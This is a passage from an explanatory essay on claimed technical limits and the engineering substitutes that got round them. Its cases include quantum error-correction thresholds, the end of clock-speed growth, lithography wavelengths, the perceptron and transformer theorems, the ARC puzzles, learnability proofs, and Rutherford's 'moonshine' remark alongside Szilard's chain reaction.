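The checks themselves introduce errors, so a bigger code might do more harm than good. In 1996 and 1997 several groups proved that it helps as long as the hardware's error rate stays below a threshold. In the surface code, which arranges qubits in a grid, the error rate of the protected qubit is roughly

ε ≈ A(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

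where p is the error rate of the hardware, p_th is the threshold (about 1%), A is a constant and d, an odd number, is the width of the grid. If p is below p_th, widening the grid by two divides the error rate by p_th/p. If p is above it, a wider grid makes things worse. The proofs assume that errors in different places are mostly independent.

Error correction continually repairs the errors caused by decoherence, so qubits don't have to stay undisturbed until the calculation ends, as had been assumed. Haroche and Raimond knew about the new codes but expected them to become extremely difficult to implement beyond a few operations. Laboratory experiments fit that expectation fairly well for the next two decades.

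In December 2024 a team at Google published the clearest evidence that hardware can get below the threshold. Each time the team widened the grid, from three to five to seven, the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.14. The largest grid used 101 qubits, had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle, and kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip. In 2025 a group led from Harvard reported a similar factor with a machine of up to 448 atoms, though over only four rounds of correction.

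If Google's factor held for larger grids, an error rate of one in a million per cycle would require a grid of width 27, with 1,457 physical qubits for each protected qubit. Nobody has shown that it would hold. With a simpler code, the same team found that bursts of errors hit many qubits together about once an hour, and the proofs assume such failures are rare. A useful machine must also run long calculations on many protected qubits at once. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking standard 2,048-bit encryption would take less than a week and just under a million physical qubits, down from the 20 million he and Martin Ekerå had estimated in 2019. Theorists have therefore refuted the claim that decoherence rules out large quantum computers in principle, but whether they are too hard to build is still an open question.

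### Clock speeds, a limit that held

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes per second. From the late 1980s to 2002, clock speeds doubled nearly every 18 months. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) quotes Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicting in April 2002 that chips would reach 30 gigahertz by 2010. He was allowing for a slowdown. Chips ran at 2.4 gigahertz that spring, and at the old rate they would have reached almost 100 gigahertz by 2010. Intel released a 3.8-gigahertz chip in 2004, and ten years later standard processors had not doubled that speed. The fastest desktop chips now peak at around 6 gigahertz.

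The obstacle was heat. A transistor that switches f times a second uses power of about

P = CV²f,

where C is its capacitance and V its voltage. For decades, engineers shrank every dimension by a factor of about 1.4 per generation and lowered the voltage to match. Capacitance fell by 1.4 and V² by 2, so even with a clock 1.4 times faster, each transistor used half the power. It also took up half the area, and the chip got no hotter.

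In the early 2000s the voltage stopped falling. A transistor needs a certain voltage to switch on, and because electrons have thermal energy, some leak through even when it is off. In an ideal conventional transistor at room temperature, lowering the switching voltage by 60 millivolts multiplies this leakage by ten. The figure depends on the temperature but not on the material, so a different semiconductor would not help. With the voltage fixed, the smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation.

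Fred Pollack of Intel had warned of this in 1999 with a graph that compared the power density of chips with that of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle. His warning held because every design built from conventional transistors faced the same thermal problem. The limit on speed isn't universal, since enthusiasts have run processors at more than 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, but few customers would want a computer that needs such cooling.

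Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Running a core faster usually requires a higher voltage, so its power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Two cores at 80% speed therefore use about as much power as one at full speed (2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02) and can do 1.6 times the work.

This replaces only part of what was lost, because some work has to happen in sequence. If a share s of a program can run in parallel on N cores, the program speeds up by a factor of

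1/((1 − s) + s/N).

When s is 90%, sixteen cores give a speed-up of 6.4, and no number of cores can give more than 10. A clock ten times faster would have sped up the whole program tenfold without any rewriting. Graphics and neural networks are much easier to divide among cores than most programs. Gelsinger had also predicted a trillion instructions a second by 2010, and by then some graphics chips could do more than a trillion arithmetic operations a second while running at around 1 gigahertz. His clock-speed forecast was far too high, but for work that could be divided this way, the industry reached roughly the performance he wanted through parallel processing.

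### Is extreme ultraviolet the last wavelength?

Hutcheson (2026), in *SPIE ALP- Are there no more wavelengths?*, reports that people at the main lithography conference's fiftieth anniversary in early 2026 revived an old question by asking whether EUV was the last wavelength. He writes that the reasons for thinking so are both economic and technical. If it is the last, he thinks Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is effectively over.

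The other way to print smaller features is to raise the NA. The newest EUV machines have an NA of 0.55, and imec's *High NA EUV lithography* describes a 2024 demonstration that printed lines with an 8-nanometre half-pitch in a single exposure. ASML, which makes the machines, and its optics partner Zeiss are studying a successor called Hyper-NA, with an NA of at least 0.75. CNA's *ASML, Zeiss say next-generation chipmaking technology may be ready in 10 years* reports on an October 2026 paper in which the companies' engineers say it could print 5-nanometre features. By the formula, that requires a k₁ of 0.28, close to the minimum of 0.25. The engineers expect that going further would probably require a shorter wavelength.

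In 2024, TweakTown published *ASML expects it will offer Hyper-NA chipmaking machines by 2030*. The 2026 paper gives a later estimate, about ten years away, and ASML hasn't committed to producing the machine.

Advocates of a shorter wavelength point to the depth of focus, which falls with the square of the NA. Blue-X, a consortium of 89 organisations according to EUV Litho's *Blue-X TWG Enters Year 3* (2026), proposes using 3.1-nanometre light with an NA of only 0.27. The consortium calculates a depth of focus of about 43 nanometres, which matches λ/NA². The same formula gives 24 nanometres for Hyper-NA. Its design could also print a 7-nanometre half-pitch with a comfortable k₁ of 0.6.

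The mirrors are a serious obstacle. EUV mirrors reflect about 70% of the light, so just under 3% is left after ten reflections. Blue-X's mirrors for 3.1 nanometres reflect about 40%, which would leave 0.01% after ten. The consortium hopes to raise reflectivity to 55 to 60%, and ten mirrors at 60% would pass 0.6% of the light. It also hopes to use fewer mirrors, which a smaller numerical aperture makes easier.

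Another objection is that light of a shorter wavelength delivers the same energy in fewer photons, and their random arrival makes the edges of lines rough. At 3.1 nanometres there are 4.4 times fewer photons than at 13.5, which roughly doubles the random variation. *IBM lithography roadmap* calculates that the image edge would be about 2.5 times steeper, which would more than compensate and make the lines 17% smoother. This result is theoretical. Blue-X has exposed resists at 3.1 nanometres but planned its first patterning experiments for November 2026.

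X-ray lithography has returned as well. The American start-up Substrate says that it can make X-rays with a compact accelerator inside the machine and that it has printed 12-nanometre features. Howells (2026) notes in *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?* that getting from a laboratory demonstration to reliable mass production could take a decade or more. If Substrate's claims are true, it has dealt with the first of Siegle's three objections to X-rays, the need for a large synchrotron.

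Hutcheson used to be sceptical about wavelengths shorter than EUV, but after the conference he was no longer sure. He also recalls that EUV was the only one of the many once-promoted successors to optical lithography to win. Cost may prove a harder objection to answer than technical difficulty. Moore said in 1995 that rising cost had come to worry him most. A lithography machine cost about $12,000 when he helped found Intel in 1968, and in 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. Xataka's *High-NA EUV todavía está llegando a las fábricas* reports that the latest EUV machines can cost $400 million, and only a handful of companies buy them. A new wavelength would need new mirrors, masks, resists and light sources, and those few customers would have to pay for all of them.

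## Artificial intelligence: proofs and arguments about what a method cannot do

Researchers have looked for limits on artificial intelligence as general as the one that stopped clock speeds from rising, and some have proved theorems. People have mostly disputed what these theorems apply to, not whether the mathematics is right. Each theorem covers an exactly defined machine or learning problem, but people usually care about a broader question, such as whether computers will ever translate well.

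### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

A perceptron is a simple artificial neuron that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's learning rule adjusts the weights after each mistake, and it always finds weights that work if any exist. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined which tasks have such weights.

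The best-known task for which they don't is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

- Neither input is on: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first is on: w₁ > t
- Only the second is on: w₂ > t
- Both are on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all four.

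Two layers are enough. One hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is on, and another outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5, which happens when exactly one input is on.

Minsky and Papert knew this, and their theorems covered stronger machines than the one above. They let a perceptron start by computing fixed features of the input, as long as each feature depended on at most k of the n inputs. They then considered parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs is on. For two inputs, this is exclusive-or. Rearranging the inputs does not change their parity, so we can average the perceptron's total over every rearrangement and the answers stay correct. The averaged total is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of inputs that are on. To get parity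 right, it must be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it again when m is 2, and so on up to n, so it must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least n. Some feature must therefore depend on the whole input, which defeats the purpose of combining many small observations.

The theorems did not cover networks with several trained layers. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement was that extending the work to such networks would be "sterile", but they called testing that judgement an important research problem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) distinguishes a narrow reading of their claim, that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions, from a broad one, that even networks with more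 layers cannot handle complex functions at any practical size. The narrow claim is still true, but later networks disproved the broad one.

They needed a new way of training. Rosenblatt's rule requires the right answer for every unit it adjusts, and nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit should output. The threshold is a further problem, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the output exactly as it was and so gives no hint of which way to go. Backpropagation, the method that solved both problems, replaces the threshold with a smooth curve such as σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the unit's total input. Every weight now has some small effect on the error, and the chain rule of calculus gives all of these effects in one backward pass. If δ_k is the rate at which the error changes with the total input of output unit k, the corresponding rate for hidden unit j is

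δ_j = σ′(a_j) Σ_k w_jk δ_k,

where w_jk is the weight from j to k. The computer changes the weight from input i to unit j by −ηδ_j x_i, where η is a small step size, and repeats this over many examples.

Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method of calculation in 1970, a year after *Perceptrons*. Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks later in the decade, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Large networks also needed faster processors and more data, which were not available until about 2012.

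Minsky and Papert wondered whether someone would find a powerful theorem guaranteeing that networks with many layers learn successfully. Nobody has found one that matches Rosenblatt's. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that choosing the weights for a network of three threshold units is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Engineers gave up the guarantee and found that training usually worked well enough, so the substitute met a slightly looser target than the one Minsky and Papert had in mind.

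### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of machine translation, from Russian into English. The system had only 250 words and six grammar rules, but it raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future, according to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem at MIT, came to think these hopes did harm. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, a 1959 survey for the US Navy, he called it unreasonable to aim for translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality, and a year later he published what he considered a proof.

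*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses the example of a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and many languages have different words for the two. A reader who knows the story chooses the playpen at once, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. In *Human Translateability Test* (1959), Ellis read the sentence to eight people without the story. Some said it made no sense or asked which kind of pen he meant, so people need the context too.

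In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that one could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for an intelligent reader, who already knows how big things are. A computer lacks that knowledge, he argued, and "no existing or imaginable program" would let it choose the right meaning.

His colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

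He also thought that early progress made the remaining work seem smaller than it was. By his estimate, a Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles all but four of the words, and leaves three options for each of those, cuts the number to about eighty. The last four words may still take many times the effort of the other sixteen, and he expected that a few per cent of cases would never be solved.

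Bar-Hillel's argument assumes that somebody has to write the knowledge down. For that method, his pessimism has held up well. Beginning in 1984, the Cyc project paid people to enter everyday knowledge by hand, and it accumulated millions of statements without producing a good translator. In places he was careful to say only that the goal was out of reach for the foreseeable future, which was true for decades, but he overreached in using the word "imaginable".

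The substitute was to learn from examples. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began to translate a French sentence f by searching for the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first term is the probability that someone would write e in English, and the second is the probability of f as a translation of e. They estimated both by counting, largely in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Bar-Hillel had known of statistical proposals. His wider survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section criticising what he called their overestimation.

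He would have had some grounds for criticising the early statistical systems too. They relied mainly on a few neighbouring words, so they could easily have missed that "pen" meant a playpen. Neural systems, which Google Translate adopted in 2016, can use much more of the context. They represent each word as a list of numbers and use backpropagation to adjust those numbers and the network's weights to improve the translations. Many sentences describe people putting one thing inside another. A network predicts such sentences better if its weights capture something about relative size, so training tends to put that information there without anyone entering it. Large language models took this further by learning to predict the next piece of text from far more material than exists in translation.

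Bar-Hillel was therefore right that a translator needs knowledge of the world, but he was wrong about how a machine could get it. His sentence is now a poor test of such knowledge, because it is famous enough to appear in the models' training data. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a fairer test, a set of similar puzzles. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the task is to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. By 2019 the best language models answered about 90% of these puzzles correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models got some of them right through word associations, so the figure overstates how much they had learned about size.

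It is harder to say whether machines in 2026 meet his full standard of matching a qualified human translator without correction. For ordinary prose in widely used languages, language models usually translate accurately and fluently, and many people use the results unedited. But claims that machines equal professionals have tended to depend on the test. In 2018 a team at Microsoft reported that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then showed professional translators whole documents instead of single sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. The main annual competition published its 2024 findings under the title *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. Systems have improved since, though they remain weaker in languages with little written text.

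According to Time's *Science*, Bar-Hillel gave up all hope that a machine would translate a real literary work acceptably. Machines now produce readable draft translations of novels, but critics and readers don't agree on what is acceptable.

One of his practical warnings still applies. A system that almost always gives a technical term the same translation will sometimes make errors that read well, so the person checking the result has no reason to question them. Hospitals and courts therefore still have good reason to pay someone who can read the original.

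### What a transformer can do in one pass, and in many

Language models use a kind of neural network called a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from other tokens into each token's representation, and the network then updates that representation. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a ten-thousand-word question goes through the same number of layers as a ten-word question.

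Theorists have determined what this rules out by comparing transformers with circuits made of logic gates. The relevant class, TC⁰, contains the problems that a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of it. Roughly, these are problems that can be solved in a fixed number of steps, with many simple operations carried out at the same time in each step.

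*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. One can build a small circuit for each calculation within a layer and connect the circuits in order. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth. It needs majority gates because attention averages numbers from across the text. The result assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of digits is fixed, the circuit does not need majority gates, and the network is weaker.

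Tasks that must be done one step at a time seem to be outside TC⁰. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups many times. A person can easily follow the ball by remembering only where it is now. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no circuit of fixed depth can do this for arbitrarily long lists of swaps. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length. So the claim that a transformer can't follow the ball rests on a conjecture, though nearly everyone in the field accepts it.

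A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token it produces becomes part of its input, so it can record a result and use it in later steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) determines how much power the extra steps add for an input of length n.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve | Example |
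|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether most of the inputs are 1 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | None known |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do | Following the ball under five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Whether one-way streets lead from one place to another |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer has to determine which symbol is now under the machine's reading head. It adds up all the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the last step when the head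 was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. Attention can do all of this in a fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. Later work has relaxed the assumption about attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 result that transformers with the usual kind of attention can imitate any Turing machine if nothing limits how much they write. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that writing out steps lets a shallow network solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

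Chain of thought is an unusually clear engineering substitute. The limit on a single pass still holds, and the network hardly changes, but engineers run it many times and use its output as memory. They came up with this without the theorem. Researchers had already reported in 2021 and 2022 that models reason better when they write out their working, and Merrill and Sabharwal set out to explain why.

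Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but they point out that training may not find that setting. They suggested that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might help it use the steps well, and companies have since trained models this way with considerable success. Another limitation is the number of steps. The method in their proof takes about n² steps to solve the one-way streets problem for an input of n tokens, so a map that takes 1,000 tokens to describe could require a million tokens of working, though they suspect that fewer would do. P also leaves out many problems that people would like to solve, assuming, as most theorists do, that it is smaller than the class NP.

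### The ARC puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC, later ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles need little knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and he wanted to measure that rather than how many skills it already has.

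In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns they have memorised, and that making them larger would not by itself enable them to deal with something new. This was narrower than the claim often attributed to him, that language models would never solve such puzzles. He expected progress to come from combining neural networks with a search through possible programs, and he had just helped launch a prize for solving the puzzles.

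At that time, GPT-4o, a leading model that answered directly, solved about 5% of the original puzzles. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which wrote long chains of thought, reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. Chollet called this a breakthrough. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, which would be close to what he had recommended, but OpenAI had not published how it worked.

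Whether o3 refuted him depends on what counts as the same method. If a language model is a network that answers in one pass from what it absorbed in training, then o3 used a different method and his criticism stands. If it is any transformer trained mainly on text, then language models did what he had said greater size would not let them do, although o3 was not just a larger model. The theorem about chains of thought gives some support to the first reading, because writing out steps changes which problems a transformer can solve.

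The second version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, shows how poorly a low score can predict later progress. The publicly released o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. Both are language models that reason in text before they answer, so in that broad sense the same method got much better. The companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether some new technique made the difference.

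ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reports two scores for that model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

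If the goal is a machine that masters unfamiliar games, I see no reason not to count the extra software as an engineering substitute. People judged the Wrights' aeroplane as a whole, including the control cables, which were not part of the engine. If the question is what the model can do without help, the lower figure is more relevant, although no model can play at all without some harness.

If the software contained hints about the games, its programmers would have done some of the adapting that the test is supposed to measure. General tools for managing memory do not raise this problem, because they would be just as useful in any other long task. One could check for hints by running the same software, unchanged, on games its designers had never seen.

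Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They dismiss rising test scores partly because test material leaks into training data and companies tune their models to the tests. The foundation keeps its scoring puzzles private, which makes leaks less likely, but a company can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The model could then score well without being able to learn something new from very little, which is the ability Chollet wants to test.

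### A proof about learning from data

Guerzhoy's survey finds that a surprising number of arguments against language models are really claims about learning, namely that training on a feasible amount of data would not produce a suitable network, even if one could exist. Such claims are usually informal. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tested GPT-2 on the prompt "Three plus five equals" and argued that completing it correctly was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, a much larger model of the same kind, did simple sums later that year, so no substitute for the method was needed.

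In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any system built in the near future can be at best a decoy. Their claim is much more ambitious than Minsky and Papert's because it is meant to cover every way of learning from data, including ways that nobody has invented.

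They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes from an ideal source. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates her task as follows. She must find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than some limit K, such that

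Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B_s is the set of suitable behaviours in situation s, and B is the set of all possible behaviours, so the fraction is the chance of picking a suitable one at random. The algorithm has to beat chance by ε(n), which may shrink as the situations get longer, but no faster than some power of 1/n. This requirement is very weak, so if even meeting it is intractable, imitating people well should be harder still.

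The proof starts from a problem known to be intractable on standard assumptions. We receive examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and we are promised that either some short program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. We have to say which. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, we could run it on the examples and test its output on fresh ones. If the output beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise none would. Her method would thus solve the intractable problem efficiently, so she cannot have one.

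Guerzhoy accepts that the proof works if the method has to learn from every possible source of examples. But Dr Ingenia only has to learn from people, whose behaviour has a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that every learning method fails on some source, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is such a source. Computer scientists had known for decades that some functions are too hard to learn.

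He supports this by substituting other tasks for human behaviour in the proof. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would apply equally well to labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even apply to deciding whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey. An argument that implies those tasks are intractable must be wrong somewhere. Similarly, Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that training a tiny network is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers train enormous ones every day because their data are not the worst case.

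Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language studies, included the missing condition when it reported that, according to the theorem, learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". In practice engineers always make such assumptions. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits images, partly because it looks for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture. The Dutch trade magazine Computable left out the condition when it reported van Rooij's view that creating human-level general intelligence is simply impossible.

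Guerzhoy considers the obvious way to repair the proof, which is to show that human behaviour itself contains something unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, including some that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could work out the procedure from the results. But people do such calculations on paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If someone deliberately leaves those steps out, the failure to learn is not very interesting. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

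He adds an argument from evolution in his later survey. Evolution is a physical process that has already produced creatures with human intelligence, and if producing them were intractable, their appearance on Earth would have been an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against the claim that nobody can create human-level cognition by any means, but it is weaker against the claim about learning from data, since evolution did not work from recordings of human behaviour and had billions of years.

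Human behaviour may be too hard to learn from examples, or nobody may find a design that suits it as well as the ImageNet networks suited images. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have proved neither, and that a proof would have to start from facts about people. He does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human-like intelligence.

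## Atomic energy, and how far the famous cases can be trusted

People who worry about AI often answer sceptics with a story about atomic energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called hopes of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nine years later a reactor was running in Chicago. The story is mostly true, but Rutherford's physics was right. We also can't tell from a handful of such stories how often experts are wrong.

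### What Rutherford ruled out

Rutherford was speaking in Leicester, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. In his laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently built a machine that fired protons at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. A proton carrying 0.5 MeV could therefore release about 35 times its own energy.

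But hardly any protons entered a nucleus. A nucleus is tens of thousands of times narrower than its atom, and it repels protons because both have a positive charge. A proton also loses energy to the electrons it passes, and it usually stops before it reaches a nucleus. Suppose that one proton in a hundred million causes a reaction, which is roughly the right scale for those experiments. The machine then uses 50 million MeV to release 17 MeV, a return of about one part in three million. A stronger beam uses proportionally more energy, so it does not improve the return. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, compares the scheme to making antimatter at a particle accelerator and burning it as fuel.

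The Times reported Rutherford's reasoning fairly well. In the passage reproduced by Backreaction, he grants that a single reaction may give much more energy than the proton supplied, but says that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". This is a claim about one method, and it still holds for a beam fired at a cold target. Stars are hot throughout, so a nucleus that fails to react can pick up energy from its surroundings and collide again.

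Reports differ on what Rutherford said about other methods. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in Nature, says he warned "those who look for sources of power in atomic transmutations" that their hopes were "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. The popular version on Today in Science History has no such limit, and neither does *Splitting the Atom* (Ashburton Guardian, 1933), a news agency report printed in New Zealand two days after the speech. In A. S. Eve's biography, Rutherford says he believed that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The Times passage alone does not establish that he forecast impossibility, but this statement, if he made it, was such a forecast, though a hedged one.

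### Szilard's way round the obstacle

James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it and it loses little energy to electrons. Rutherford knew its value, and the Nature report calls it a very powerful weapon of research. But physicists made neutrons by firing charged particles at elements such as beryllium, and most of those particles missed. A power station that had to make all its neutrons this way would have had much the same problem as one that used protons.

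In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that the newspaper reports set him thinking as he walked around London. As he crossed Southampton Row, it occurred to him that some element might emit two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. A large enough mass of that element could then keep a reaction going, and the experimenter would need to supply only the first few neutrons.

Let k be the average number of neutrons from each reaction that go on to cause another. One initial reaction then leads to a total of

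1 + k + k² + k³ + …

reactions. If k is less than 1, the sum is 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.9 gives only ten reactions. If k is above 1, the number grows until something stops it. When k is 2, the number after eighty doublings is about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

The value of k depends on size, because neutrons escape through the surface of a lump but cause reactions throughout its volume. As the lump gets bigger, its volume grows faster than its surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Newcomb had used the same geometry to argue against large flying machines, but in a chain reaction it makes larger size an advantage. Szilard described the smallest mass that could sustain a chain reaction, now called the critical mass, in a patent application in the spring of 1934. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy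 the world's major cities, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

The chain reaction was an engineering substitute because it released atomic energy without requiring more efficient proton beams. But in 1933 Szilard did not know of an element that would work. He favoured beryllium, partly because an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium made it look unstable. When he proposed testing a large piece of beryllium, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard also wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements, but he couldn't interest other physicists in the idea.

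The missing piece was fission, the splitting of uranium when it absorbs neutrons. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in December 1938, though they were not looking for a source of power. Szilard writes in *America 1938 through November 1940* that he saw at once that a chain reaction might be possible if fission also released neutrons. Early in 1939, groups in New York and Paris measured roughly two neutrons for each fission, according to The Danish Peace Academy. The Chicago reactor started up in December 1942.

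### Fermi's ten per cent

Before those measurements, Szilard tried to persuade the physicist Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to take the danger seriously. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", so Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, went to ask him why. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reproduces the conversation from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction might follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

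Rabi objected to treating a one-in-ten chance of disaster as a reason to do nothing, though he did not dispute the estimate. Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was far too low. Nobody had yet seen a chain reaction, but Yudkowsky wouldn't have expected anyone to have seen one even if it were possible, and he knew of no physical reason to think it unlikely. He suspected that Fermi was playing the sober doubter and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply, though he allowed that this might be unkind to a famously good estimator.

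The physics partly supports Yudkowsky. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. A uranium nucleus about to split may contain 92 protons and 144 neutrons. It can split into barium and krypton, whose common stable forms have only 130 neutrons between them, so the fragments start with about fourteen too many. They can release some of these at once or turn them into protons by radioactive decay. The fragments were quite likely to release a few neutrons, so ten per cent looks low for that step alone.

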